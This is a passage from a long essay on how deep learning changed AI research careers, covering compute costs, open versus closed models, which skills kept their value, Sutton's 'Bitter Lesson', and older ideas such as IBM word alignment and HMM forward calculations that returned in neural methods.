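| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | Splits rare words into common pieces | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 10 hours |
| Transformer (2017) | The network design behind LLMs | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 2 days |
| RMSNorm (2019) | Keeps the numbers inside a network at a stable size | 1.37 × 10²⁰ | 7 days |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Calculates attention with less movement of data in memory | 6.22 × 10²⁰ | 30 days |

Rico Sennrich and his colleagues at Edinburgh introduced byte-pair encoding to neural translation, and Sennrich also co-wrote the RMSNorm paper. Both techniques came from research that needed little compute, and models far larger than a university could train now use them.

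The real amounts of computing were higher, because Barnett could count only published experiments. Some techniques also need many GPUs at once, however briefly. Developing ZeRO, which divides a model's training between GPUs, took almost no operations but used hardware as fast as about 333 of the workstation cards. Among techniques that needed a significant amount of computing, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue, the typical new technique in 2028 will require hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s.

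Counting techniques also treats them as equally important. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates, partly by extrapolation, that two changes could account for most of the progress in training methods between 2017 and 2023: replacing older recurrent networks with transformers, and better balancing a model's size with the amount of training text. The benefits of both depend on scale. A university could have run the original transformer experiments, but it would have needed far more computing power to learn how much the design improves with scale.

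Papers from groups with little hardware can still be influential. In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) extracted GPU details from 13,921 papers at three leading language conferences. Among the 2025 papers that gave enough detail, the median hardware was equivalent to four A100 data-centre GPUs. Each year from 2020 to 2023, the 20% of papers with the most powerful hardware had 84% to 90% of the total computing capacity but only 27% to 32% of the citations. After adjustment for other factors, ten times as much hardware was associated with a rise of only 3.5 percentile points in citation rank.

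These results probably make the position of small groups look better than it is. Only 38.5% of the papers gave both the type and the number of GPUs, and projects that failed for lack of computing power never became papers. The 3.5-point figure also comes from ranking each paper against others on the same topic. Syntax and discourse needed less hardware than LLM agents or code generation, but a paper can rank highly among syntax papers and still have few readers. Parsing, which is part of syntax, had almost disappeared from EMNLP by 2025.

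### Problems the next models solved

Ignat and colleagues wrote in 2023 that LLMs were weak at numerical reasoning and that general LLMs translated less well than systems built for translation. The second claim was out of date by 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall in the yearly translation contest. LLMs have also improved at numerical reasoning and now solve research-level mathematics problems.

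They suggested connecting LLMs to tools such as calculators and search engines to remedy poor reasoning. This was a good idea, and companies acted on it. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) lists web search, links to other programs and hidden reasoning steps among the parts that a commercial system may now contain. A student who chose this direction in 2023 could have been right about its promise and still been overtaken by companies.

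Some translation researchers tried to make up for limited data by using the grammatical structure of sentences. When a method worked on small data sets, Google tested it on its own much larger ones. According to Saphra and colleagues, none of this work on syntax or meaning produced a lasting invention, and Google's statistical system was still a phrase table when neural networks replaced it.

This difficulty also affects research on toy problems, which are simple tasks that let researchers prove or demonstrate a method's advantage with little compute. Togelius and Yannakakis recommend them, but the examples they expected to be influential had also worked on more demanding game and robot benchmarks. A theoretical guarantee is safer if it holds at any size, which Saphra and colleagues point out is usually true of guarantees about an algorithm's efficiency.

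### Languages with little text

Saphra and colleagues argue that many problems are limited more by a lack of data than by a lack of computing power. Google Translate's statistical system began with only Arabic and English. To extend translation to other languages, researchers needed parallel texts, which they collected from the European Parliament, the legislature of Nunavut in northern Canada, and the Bible. They also quickly assembled a Haitian Creole collection after the 2010 earthquake.

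Companies have since taken over part of the work on languages with little available text. Tencent, for example, has made gains on such languages, but its tests covered only about a hundred of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. In 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT's release, the yearly translation contest still included tests for languages with little text.

Changing language didn't protect researchers from changes in the tasks themselves. Work on African languages also moved from named entity recognition towards text generation.

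### Testing models

Small groups can influence large systems by improving evaluation. Developers often train systems to do well on a measure of quality, as translation researchers did with BLEU, so a better measure can lead to better systems.

Saphra and colleagues also expected evaluation to get harder, because good systems make subtle mistakes. Human judges are imperfect too. In early translation contests, their comparisons of pairs of translations often did not produce a consistent ranking. They also tend to reward fluent text even when it is inaccurate. Saphra and colleagues recommend testing what people can do with the output, for example by asking them questions about a text they have read only in translation.

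The prediction has held up well. In the 2025 translation contest, the system that came first on automatic scores did considerably worse with human judges. But academics have lost part of the work of building the measures. *GEMBA-MQM* (2023) used GPT-4 to mark errors in translations, and its method was the best available at ranking translation systems. The paper warned that outsiders could not know whether GPT-4 had seen the test data or whether a later version would give the same scores. By 2026 the Amsterdam group had found Gemini a better judge than the specialised measures the group tested.

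### Overlooked problems and other sciences

Togelius and Yannakakis had mostly followed their own advice to work on subjects that large companies neglect. About 15 years earlier, they had helped start a research community on procedural content generation, in which programs create parts of a video game, such as its levels. Few people cared at the time. The technique later became more important to the games industry, and it also helped programs trained by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method, cope with new situations.

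This is a success, but it is weak evidence that the same choice would work for others, because people who chose an obscure subject that stayed obscure are less likely to write career advice. Togelius and Yannakakis also warn that the most influential AI conferences may reject work on niche subjects.

They suggest finding collaborators in other university departments. One of them, for example, had worked with urban designers to make streets around MIT and Harvard more comfortable. A project like this may do more for the other discipline than for AI. It could also take the researcher far from their existing audience, and the studies of physicists and other scientists found that such moves tended to reduce citations.

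Other disciplines can use models that are cheap to run. *Lab Scale AI* (2024) found that fine-tuning made open models competitive with closed models given only a few examples. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), a guide for political scientists, points out that fine-tuning a local model has a single fixed cost, while a company can raise the price of its model or withdraw it mid-project. It adds that sending data to an outside company is a particular concern in research on armed conflict. But cheap models don't suit every task. In the 2026 translation contest, human judges scored the smaller open models much lower than GPT-5.5 or Gemini.

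### Open models built for research

Togelius and Yannakakis also recommended analysing existing models, either by looking for the mechanisms inside them or by finding ways to break them. Looking for mechanisms requires access to a model's parameters, so this work has depended on companies and non-profits that release them. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, a report from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, found that among the sampled papers that used open models, nearly 90% had academic authors, around half had company authors, and about 35% had both.

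A model's parameters alone don't answer every question about it. People were surprised that ChatGPT could play chess, though badly. *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines* (Rogers, 2023) argued that this is unsurprising if the training text contained many chess games, which outsiders could not check. Outsiders can make such checks on OLMo, the Allen Institute's open model, because the institute publishes the training data, the code and copies of the model saved during training. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) treats OLMo as proof that a fully open model can be competitive, but adds that closed models still dominate research use.

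Consortia have also built open models. A large collaboration between institutions produced BLOOM, a multilingual model about the size of GPT-3, and universities and companies developed StarCoder together. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), a study of 14 open LLM projects, found that computing was a constraint even for well-funded organisations. One participant described Canada's national platform as "good enough compute, not excellent". Some projects got time on national supercomputers, whose operators wanted partners to show that the machines worked for large training runs. Cloud companies also gave research credits, often on condition that the results were public.

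These projects help with the career problem as well as the cost, because people who will never train a large model can study one that others have built. But many university researchers still rely on open models that companies could stop releasing.

### Science or free product testing?

Rogers argues that researchers can't meaningfully study closed models and shouldn't have to compare their own systems with them. If a new system beats or loses to GPT-4, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the cause is the method, the size of the model or test questions in the training data. Building a benchmark is expensive, and OpenAI may train on the questions once someone has sent them to its service. When researchers report a failure, the company can fix those particular examples without fixing the cause. In her view, the researchers have then given it free data that helps it hide the problem.

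*Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) adds that companies change their models to increase profits, not to understand language. Scientists have always bought commercial software and equipment, as *GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling* (2024) acknowledges, but with these models they are studying the product itself.

But closed models are often the strongest, and many people use them. Rogers herself calls independent analysis of commercial systems "strictly necessary". She recommends studies whose findings a company can't simply patch, such as whether people trust a chatbot's answers too readily or whether students learn more by using one.

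Michaelov and colleagues make the disagreement easier to settle by asking what a researcher wants to find out.

| Aim | Is a closed model enough? | Are open weights enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a task | Yes | Yes |
| Produce candidate solutions that people can check | Yes | Yes |
| Measure how a model behaves | Only in principle | Yes |
| Compare models | Only in principle | Yes |
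| Explain a model from its behaviour | Only in principle | Yes |
| Explain its internal mechanisms | No | Sometimes |

Researchers could rely on companies' models only if the companies offered much more than they do now, such as lasting access to fixed versions. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of recognising prime numbers on which the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by as much as 60% in three months of 2023. OpenAI has since withdrawn both GPT-3.5 versions tested. Instructions and filters that the company adds can also change the answers, so a researcher can't tell which part of the system produced an answer.

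By this standard, Callison-Burch learned something real from his experiments with GPT-3 on his students' dissertation topics, because he only needed to know that a machine could do the work. A paper that ranks current commercial models on a new task is much closer to product testing, since its results may not apply to the next versions.

Rogers's proposal has had some effect. ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing system for the field's main conferences, now tells reviewers not to ask for comparisons with closed models. Michaelov and colleagues know of no other research venue with a policy on closed models. They also cite surveys showing that researchers commonly use these models and, in many cases, are using them more.

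## Which skills kept their value?

The skills that kept the most value after deep learning arrived were designing experiments, analysing errors, evaluating results and building datasets, which researchers use to find out whether a system works. Knowledge of probability and optimisation also remained useful, because neural networks depend on both. Skill in designing features lost the most value.

One sign that a skill kept its value is that people who had it did better after the change than similar people who lacked it. Another is that the field's central work still uses it. The first is more convincing, because a skill that newcomers can learn in a few weeks can stay in use without giving established researchers an advantage.

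No study appears to have measured the return to a single skill. Bao and colleagues come closest. They found that researchers whose topics were already close to deep learning published more afterwards, but working on a similar topic involves many skills. Most of the other evidence is testimony, often from people who did well. Gururaja and colleagues, for example, interviewed researchers who had stayed in the field. For most skills, the evidence is their continued use and a few individual careers.

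### Probability and optimisation

Translation researchers of the 2000s and today's LLM developers both work with models that assign probabilities to text. In the earlier n-gram example, counting gave "cold" a probability of 0.02 after "it is". A neural network has no table of counts. Training adjusts its probability for "cold", q, to make an average penalty as small as possible. Slightly simplified, the penalty is −ln q when the next word is "cold" and −ln(1 − q) when it is anything else, which gives an average of

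−0.02 ln q − 0.98 ln(1 − q).

If a word follows a given context 2% of the time, an n-gram model based on counts gives it a probability of 0.02. A neural network that gives it probability q has an average loss of −0.02 ln q − 0.98 ln(1 − q). This is 0.102 at q = 0.01 and 0.110 at q = 0.05. It is lowest, at 0.098, when q = 0.02, which matches the count. Someone who had worked on n-gram models therefore already understood the network's training objective. The network was new in using the same parameters for every context, so it can also give sensible probabilities for word sequences it has never seen.

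Saphra and colleagues describe how Schwenk and others put a neural language model into a statistical translation system in 2006. The idea attracted little interest until a 2014 paper revisited it and won a best paper award at ACL.

Optimisation, the mathematics of finding the settings that give the lowest error, remained central because it is how networks are trained. But some of the older expertise stopped applying, because a deep network's error, unlike a support vector machine's, isn't guaranteed to have a single lowest point that an algorithm will reach. Practical habits carried over more easily. Ross Girshick, for example, trained R-CNN's classifiers on background regions that were hard to tell from objects, as he had done with part models.

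### Experiments and error analysis

Researchers can find out which parts of a system matter by removing or changing one part at a time, keeping everything else the same and measuring the difference. Dalal and Triggs did this with each stage of HOG in 2005, and the method works just as well on neural networks.

*The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026), a review of 186 papers, describes two recent examples. Tan and colleagues removed the language model from three well-known systems for forecasting time series, such as electricity demand. The remaining systems were far smaller and forecast as well or better. Fatemi and colleagues asked a language model questions about graphs (networks of linked points) and changed only how the text described each graph. Accuracy varied by 4.8 to 61.8 percentage points, depending on the task.

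Li Deng and Girshick had both learned this kind of work on older systems, and went on to analyse the errors of neural ones.

Researchers still need to check their work carefully. One person interviewed by Gururaja and colleagues discovered an hour before a deadline that the students on the paper had mistakenly used two different tokenizers, programs that split text into pieces. They submitted the paper anyway, reasoning that a correction could only improve the results. Another interviewee described popular evaluation code that relied on an unstated assumption about the format of its input, which greatly inflated scores on a well-known dataset.

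### Evaluation

Evaluation skills have outlasted several of the measures researchers built with them. Senior interviewees recalled that before the 1990s, people judged language systems mostly by watching demonstrations. Benchmarks spread as statistical methods replaced hand-written rules, and in 2001 DARPA, the US military research agency, began requiring yearly scores from the projects it funded. Benchmarks remained in use through the field's next two paradigm changes.

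Word error rate, the standard measure in speech recognition, remained usable without revision when neural networks arrived because it only compares the output with a correct transcript. BLEU, which scores translations by matching phrases, has been less reliable. As early as 2005, researchers pointed out that it might favour systems that translate phrase by phrase, and LLM judges now rank translations better than specialised automatic measures do.

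Philipp Koehn and Ondřej Bojar carried this expertise over by running translation contests throughout both changes. Adam Lopez also carried it over. In 2012, he criticised the inconsistent human rankings in those contests, and he later worked with Saphra and others to apply the same criticism to the human preferences that companies use to train chatbots. They recommend that people score separate qualities of a text instead of giving a single overall preference.

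Each benchmark now stays useful for less time. One interviewee remembered researchers working for about 20 years to improve scores on part-of-speech tagging, which labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. Newer benchmarks can last a few years or only months. This makes the skill of building them more useful, but the builder of any one benchmark gets less lasting credit.

### Building datasets

The neural translation systems of 2016 learned from the same kind of parallel text as the statistical ones, including Europarl, the collection of European Parliament proceedings that Koehn published in 2005.

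Fei-Fei Li's work on ImageNet shows how much judgement goes into building a dataset. Li and Krishna explain that a search for "German shepherd" mostly returned neat, centred portraits, which would have taught a program little about dogs in ordinary photographs. The team therefore searched for phrases such as "German shepherd in the kitchen" and translated queries into other languages. Its categories came from WordNet, a database of word meanings that the psychologist George Miller had developed by 1990. Deep learning in vision later relied partly on this manual work, although the people who did it had a different purpose.

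Dataset building has also gained status. Gururaja and colleagues' interviewees agreed that the field used to undervalue it, and one said that people now celebrate it. In areas such as medical imaging, a shortage of specialist knowledge still limits what a team can build, because online crowd workers don't have the expertise to label a mammogram.

### Research software

Writing research software remained a valuable skill, but most of the programs lost their value. Moses let small groups build phrase-based translators, but encoder-decoder networks did not use its phrase tables. Hieu Hoang, one of its main developers, still works on translation. Kaldi lasted longer because hybrid speech recognisers still needed the GMM-HMM alignments it produced.

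Shared software became more important after deep learning arrived. One interviewee recalled that researchers used to spend about 90% of their time re-implementing other people's papers. Others described popular libraries as a kind of hidden funding, because they let a small group attempt projects it otherwise couldn't.

The skill now benefits fewer people directly, because most groups no longer write their own tools. But several interviewees had found bugs in the libraries they relied on, so groups still need someone who understands the code.

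### Knowledge of the problem

Knowing the problem well helped researchers decide how to use the new methods. For example, the R-CNN team chose carefully which regions to count as background, and Rico Sennrich and his colleagues used English-only text.

*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) is a rare direct test of the value of domain knowledge, although it tested an LLM and not people. The LLM designed neural networks for several tasks without being told what the data represented, and then for four of them with that information. Knowing the subject gave large gains on two tasks that involve arithmetic on images of handwritten digits, but made almost no difference on a third, identifying the author of a text. The LLM also explored less when it knew the subject, going straight to a design that seemed suitable instead of first trying many kinds of model. Knowledge of a subject could make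 human experts explore less too.

### The skills that lost most

**Designing features** lost its central place in speech, vision and language, and experts in particular features such as SIFT lost much of their advantage. One interviewee dismissed both feature engineering and prompt engineering (finding the wording that gets the best answers from an LLM) as pseudoscience. People still design features in some areas. In *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026), which covers a data-science competition, one team said that features based on knowledge of the subject beat blind automation in all seventeen challenges it attempted. This is the team's own account.

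Researchers may lose their advantage even where their knowledge remains useful. *AutoMLGen* (2025) describes a system that gives coding agents a library of machine learning advice, including principles of feature engineering. A beginner with such an agent can use knowledge that once took years to learn.

**Tuning pipelines.** Researchers no longer had to tune the separate components of statistical translation systems once neural networks replaced them, but designing and training networks required similar work. Researchers have automated part of that work with programs that search for good designs. According to Li and Krishna, the first searches needed too much computing, and later ones limited the options to repeated blocks like those in successful hand-designed networks.

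Linguistic rules have lost nearly all their use as components of leading systems. Statistical methods had already replaced most of them by the early 2000s, and later attempts to add grammar to translation systems had no lasting effect. Linguistic knowledge is still used to build datasets and judge output. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025) maintains that curated knowledge is as valuable as ever, although it has left the mainstream. The paper proposes more work of that kind, so its supporters have an interest in the claim.

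### Sutton's "Bitter Lesson"

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, makes the strongest argument that knowledge of a subject loses to computing power. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) describes a pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build what they know into a system, which helps at first and is satisfying. Progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from a general method that uses much more computing power, through search or learning.

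Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" gives four main examples of general methods that use more computation beating methods built on human knowledge. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. The same happened in Go about 20 years later. In a DARPA speech contest in the 1970s, systems using knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract lost to statistical systems based on hidden Markov models. Vision researchers later gave up SIFT for convolutional networks. The speech example also shows that a win can be temporary, because neural networks later replaced half of the statistical method that had benefited from computing in the 1970s.

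Saphra and colleagues report that each doubling of the training text improved translation BLEU scores by about the same amount, which helps explain the pattern. Suppose a doubling adds one point, and a team spends two years building a grammar component that adds two. A rival can match it with four times as much text. If computing power is the only limit and doubles every two years, the rival will need four years to catch up.

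But the team could also use four times as much text and keep its component, which would put it two points ahead. Sutton's conclusion therefore also depends on the claim that built-in knowledge gets in the way of scaling. He admits that the two approaches need not conflict, but says they do in practice, because time spent on one leaves less for the other, researchers become attached to their approach, and built-in knowledge tends to make a method more complicated and harder to scale.

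His examples support this claim, but he chose them himself and did not count cases where built-in knowledge lasted. He also judges the work by what became of the systems. He calls the effort to put human knowledge into speech recognisers a colossal waste of researchers' time, but researchers also learned from it how to collect data and run fair comparisons, and they kept using those skills.

### The replies

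The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied a week later, in *A Better Lesson*, that deep learning had moved the human work elsewhere. His first example was convolution. A layer that turns an image of 32 × 32 pixels into 32 × 32 outputs needs 1,024 × 1,024 weights, or about a million, if every output depends on every pixel. A convolutional layer that applies one 5 × 5 filter across the whole image needs 25. It needs fewer because people built in their knowledge that nearby pixels are related and that the same object can appear anywhere in an image.

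Sutton had allowed for this, writing that modern networks use only convolution and certain invariances. But he also wrote that researchers should stop building in ideas about space and symmetries, and convolution builds in assumptions about both.

Brooks also argued that choosing and labelling training images puts knowledge into a system, just as programming does. He mentioned a network that read a stop sign with tape on it as a speed-limit sign, which no person would do, because people know that stop signs are red. Engineers could program a network to recognise colours under different lighting or collect enough labelled images for it to learn to, and both take human effort. Li's team chose the images for ImageNet carefully, which supports his argument.

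His practical objections have held up less well. He thought the growing cost of computing made the approach unsustainable, but companies have since spent hundreds of billions of dollars on it.

Brooks's argument that networks also need ingenuity is reassuring for the field but less so for individual researchers. It offers little to a SIFT specialist if the ingenuity has to come from someone else.

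Other people object to Sutton's standard of success. KDnuggets' *Compute Goes Brrr* (2020) points out that many researchers want to understand intelligence as well as get the best scores. A linguist who studies how languages work can accept Sutton's account of the history and continue that work.

### What work from 2025 and 2026 adds

Several recent papers accept part of Sutton's argument but dispute how widely it applies. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) agrees that scale is necessary but argues that it does not fully explain recent progress. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) agrees that subject knowledge is becoming less useful but argues that systems specialising in one subject are still worth building. In *The New Associationism*, Rothschild (2026) stresses that deep learning owes much to network design as well as to learning from feedback.

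Rezaee reviewed work on nine kinds of data, including tables, graphs, proteins and chemistry, to see whether a language model can replace the systems designed for each. Language models did well when there were very few examples to learn from, but Rezaee found no evidence that they could replace the specialized systems in general. In several fields, researchers tried a text-only approach, found it inadequate and added information about the data's structure back. Protein researchers, for instance, added symbols that describe a protein's three-dimensional shape.

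Rezaee concludes that specialisation has moved rather than disappeared, which is close to Brooks's view. Rezaee did the review alone, and an independent rater agreed only moderately with its rule for choosing papers. The review also compares systems, so it doesn't show whether the people adding structure back had worked on it before.

Sutton is unsure whether LLMs confirm his argument. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he said that LLMs use massive computation but also take in a great deal of human knowledge through the text they learn from. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. If he is right, collecting human-made text and labels could lose much of its value too. Evaluation would probably keep more of its value, because a system that learns by trial and error still needs a definition of success.

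## Which older ideas came back inside deep learning?

Deep learning reused ideas from statistical translation, speech recognition, object detection, computer graphics and control theory. Neural network researchers usually read about an older idea and built it into a network themselves, so the idea could survive without much benefit to the people who knew it best. The clearest exception is object detection, where specialists in the old method built its ideas into networks.

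### Descent and resemblance

Some older ideas came back because a network's designers knew them and used them. In other cases, someone showed later that part of a network does the same thing as an older method. Mahendran and Vedaldi, for example, implemented HOG as a convolutional network. This is only a resemblance, because LeCun's digit-reading network dates from 1989 and HOG from 2005, so convolutional networks can't have come from HOG.

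An older idea's return in deep learning is evidence that older knowledge helped build the new system only if the new method was derived from that idea. The simplest test is whether the paper that introduced the method cites the old idea and uses it in the design. Citations alone can mislead, because people sometimes cite work out of courtesy and sometimes learn an idea from a textbook without citing its source.

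### Word alignment and attention

Statistical translation systems needed to know which words in a sentence matched which words in its translation. In 1993 Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues, in *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation*, described five models for working this out, now usually called the IBM models after their employer. The training text shows which sentences belong together but not which words do, so the models treat the alignment as a hidden variable. In the second model, the probability of the French word in position j is

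p(f_j | English sentence) = Σ_i a(i | j) × t(f_j | e_i).

Here t is the probability that the English word e_i produces the French word f_j. The weight a(i | j) is the probability that the French word at position j comes from the English word at position i, and it depends only on i, j and the lengths of the two sentences. The sum includes an extra "empty" English word to account for French words with no English counterpart.

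Multiplying these sums together for all the French words gives the total over all possible alignments. If both sentences have ten words, each French word can come from any of eleven places, so there are 11¹⁰, or about 26 billion, alignments. The formula covers them all with ten sums of eleven terms. Training starts with a guess at the probabilities, uses it to estimate how often each pair of words is connected, recalculates the probabilities from those estimates, and repeats.

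Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, wanted to improve encoder-decoders on long sentences. Their network keeps a separate list of numbers, h_i, for each English word instead of one list for the whole sentence. Before writing each French word, it calculates

c = Σ_i α_i × h_i, where α_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_k exp(s_k).

A small network inside the larger one computes the score s_i from h_i and the decoder's current state. The second formula turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.

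Bahdanau and his co-authors use the translation of "the man" as "l'homme" to show why a soft alignment helps. A hard alignment connects "l'" to "the" alone, but the choice between "le", "la", "les" and "l'" depends on the noun that follows. A soft alignment gives the decoder a mixture of both words. With invented scores of 1.0 for "the" and 0.6 for "man" before the first French word, the weights are 0.60 and 0.40.

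Both formulas are weighted sums over the English words. The IBM model predicts the French word separately from each English word and averages the predictions, whereas attention averages the descriptions of the English words and the decoder makes one prediction from the result. The attention weights also depend on what the words are, while the weights in the second IBM model depend only on the words' positions. With attention, the alignment is no longer a hidden variable. The network calculates it directly, so ordinary training can adjust it along with everything else.

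Neural network researchers who had read the translation literature brought over the idea of alignment, but not the formula. The 2014 paper has "align" in its title, contrasts its method with the hidden alignments of traditional systems, and cites Philipp Koehn's textbook on statistical translation when it discusses words with no counterpart. It does not cite the IBM paper.

Adding attention to a plain encoder-decoder raised its BLEU score on English-to-French translation from 17.8 to 26.8. Longer training raised the score to 28.5, still below the 33.3 of Moses, the phrase-based system. The network had a vocabulary of only 30,000 words per language, and on sentences without unknown words it scored 36.2, against 35.6 for Moses.

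Koehn and Rebecca Knowles later tested how closely attention corresponds to word alignment. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017), they compared the attention weights of Edinburgh's neural systems with the output of fast-align, a statistical alignment program. Attention sometimes linked words that neither the program nor a person would have matched, and they argued that it does not play the same role as word alignment did. Translation systems with attention no longer needed a separate alignment step, so alignment specialists gained little from the revival beyond having their programs used for comparison.

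### The forward algorithm and connectionist temporal classification

Hybrid speech recognisers took their alignments from an existing GMM-HMM. In 2006, Alex Graves and colleagues introduced connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which made this unnecessary by summing the probabilities of all possible alignments, as Brown and colleagues had done with word alignments.

At each frame, a CTC network assigns a probability to every letter and to a special blank symbol. To turn a path (one symbol per frame) into text, CTC merges repeated symbols and then drops the blanks (Hannun, 2017, *Sequence Modeling With CTC*). The blank lets the network output double letters, since "l, blank, l" becomes "ll" while "l, l" becomes "l".

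Suppose a recording has two frames. The network gives "a" a probability of 0.6 in the first and 0.5 in the second, and the rest goes to the blank. Three paths spell "a":

- "a" then "a": 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30
- "a" then blank: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30
- blank then "a": 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20

The three paths have a total probability of 0.8. The only other path, two blanks, has a probability of 0.2 and gives an empty transcript. Training adjusts the network to raise the total for the correct transcript, and nobody has to decide which of the three paths is right.

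Listing the paths soon becomes impossible. A ten-letter word without double letters, spread over 100 frames, has about 4 × 10²¹ of them. The forward algorithm, which speech researchers already used with hidden Markov models (HMMs), avoids the list by keeping running totals. For the example above they are:

| Progress so far | After frame 1 | After frame 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only blanks | 0.4 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 |
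| Now on "a" | 0.6 | (0.4 + 0.6) × 0.5 = 0.5 |
| "a" finished, blank since | 0 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 |

The last two rows both spell "a", so the total for "a" is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. The ten-letter word needs 21 rows and 100 columns, or 2,100 totals. A GMM-HMM's decoder fills in the same kind of table, but keeps the best path to each entry instead of the sum.

An HMM's total includes the probability of each move between states and the probability of the sound given each state. CTC leaves out the move probabilities and uses the network's probability of each symbol given the sound, so it doesn't need the division by state frequency that hybrids used.

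The calculation in connectionist temporal classification (CTC) descends from the one used in hidden Markov models (HMMs). Graves and his colleagues, who worked on recurrent neural networks, described HMMs as the dominant method for labelling sequences, and compared CTC with both an HMM and a hybrid of an HMM and a neural network. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois teach the calculation as "the CTC forward algorithm", after the HMM algorithm of that name. In the mid-1990s, handwriting researchers had already adapted the HMM calculation to produce training targets for a recurrent network.

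Some HMM specialists gained from CTC because it raised questions they were well equipped to answer. In *HMM vs. CTC for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Raissi, Zhou and colleagues (2022) trained both kinds of model from scratch by summing over all paths. They compared the models' accuracy and how well each located words in time, since later uses of a transcript may depend on that timing. The last author was Hermann Ney, whose group treated CTC as one arrangement of states among several.

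### Part models rewritten as a network

In September 2014, less than a year after R-CNN appeared, Ross Girshick and his Berkeley colleagues went back to the deformable part model that R-CNN had beaten. Girshick, Iandola and colleagues (2014), in *Deformable Part Models are Convolutional Neural Networks*, took each step of the old detection program and found a network layer that does the same thing. Matching a template against every position in an image is already a convolution. The harder step was finding the best place for each part, which they wrote as

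D(p) = max over q of [f(q) − d(p − q)],

where f(q) is how well the part matches at position q, and d is a penalty that grows with the distance from its expected position p.

Girshick and colleagues showed that max pooling, a standard layer in convolutional networks, is a special case of how part models place parts. A part model picks the position with the highest match score after subtracting a penalty for distance from the part's expected position. Suppose the match scores at positions 0, 1 and 2 are 1, 2 and 7, the expected position is 0, and the penalty is the distance squared. The adjusted scores are 1 − 0 = 1, 2 − 1 = 1 and 7 − 4 = 3, so the part goes to position 2 and contributes 3. Max pooling takes the highest score within a fixed window, which is equivalent to a penalty of zero inside the window and infinite outside it. With a window reaching one position to each side of the expected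 position, it would return 2. A part model can learn the shape of the penalty, while the size of a pooling window is fixed in advance.

Part models also match neural networks in how they handle different views of an object. A part model keeps a separate set of templates for each view, such as the side or the front of a car, and uses whichever set scores highest. This is mathematically the same as maxout, a network unit that Goodfellow and colleagues described in 2013.

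The combined detector descends from the older part models, while max pooling and maxout resemble older ideas. Experts in the older methods built the detector. Girshick had maintained the part-model software, and the team modified that code, replacing HOG with the output of a network's fifth layer.

The detector did much better than part models on HOG. It also slightly beat a version of R-CNN that used the same network features without fine-tuning, and ran about 20 times faster. But adding four parts to a whole-object template raised mean average precision by only 0.9 percentage points, with gains in 16 of the 20 kinds of object. The parts probably added little because each learned feature already covered a patch 163 pixels wide, while a HOG cell covers only 8, so the network was already doing much of the part recognition.

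Other researchers kept trying to build deformable parts into neural networks. *End-to-End Integration of a Convolutional Network, Deformable Parts Model and Non-Maximum Suppression* (2014) describes a layer that searches for each part only in a small window around its expected position. *Deformable Part-based Fully Convolutional Network for Object Detection* (2017) describes a detector that learns its parts without part labels. The paper reports better classification and more accurate boxes with little extra computation.

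The experts gained a faster detector and a paper in the new style. They were already succeeding with R-CNN, so none of them needed this revival to save their career.

### Rendering and splatting

Computer graphics programs had long produced images of clouds or medical scans by volume rendering, which adds up the colour and opacity of points along the line of sight behind each pixel. The rule is

pixel colour = Σ_i c_i × α_i × (1 − α_1) × … × (1 − α_{i−1}),

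where c_i is the colour of the i-th point from the camera and α_i is its opacity. If a red point with an opacity of 0.5 lies in front of a blue one with an opacity of 0.8, the pixel gets 0.5 of the red and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 of the blue. The remaining 0.1 comes from whatever is behind them.

Neural radiance fields (NeRF), introduced in 2020, use this rule with a network that supplies the colour and opacity at any point in a scene. The rule involves only multiplication and addition, so training can compare the calculated pixel with a real photograph and pass the error back to the network. The trained model can show the scene from angles nobody photographed. Rendering is slow, however. A high-definition image has about 2 million pixels, so showing 30 images a second requires about 62 million lines of sight. With 100 points on each, the network would have to run over 6 billion times a second.

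*3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering* (2023) reports rendering at least 30 high-definition images a second at the quality of the best earlier method. It represents the scene as many soft, semi-transparent blobs, each a three-dimensional bell curve with its own position, shape, colour and opacity. The program projects the blobs onto the image, which graphics researchers call splatting, and blends them from front to back with the rule above. Training still adjusts everything to match the photographs, but the method uses no neural network. The blobs, an older representation, replace the network that had brought the blending rule back into use.

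Volume rendering in NeRF descends from graphics, since NeRF uses the graphics rule unchanged. Splatting probably descends from graphics too. It shares its name with an older graphics technique, and the 2023 paper lists its subjects as rendering, point-based models and rasterisation (drawing shapes directly onto the grid of pixels), all established graphics topics. This is weaker evidence than a stated debt to particular earlier work, but it suggests that people familiar with graphics brought splatting over.

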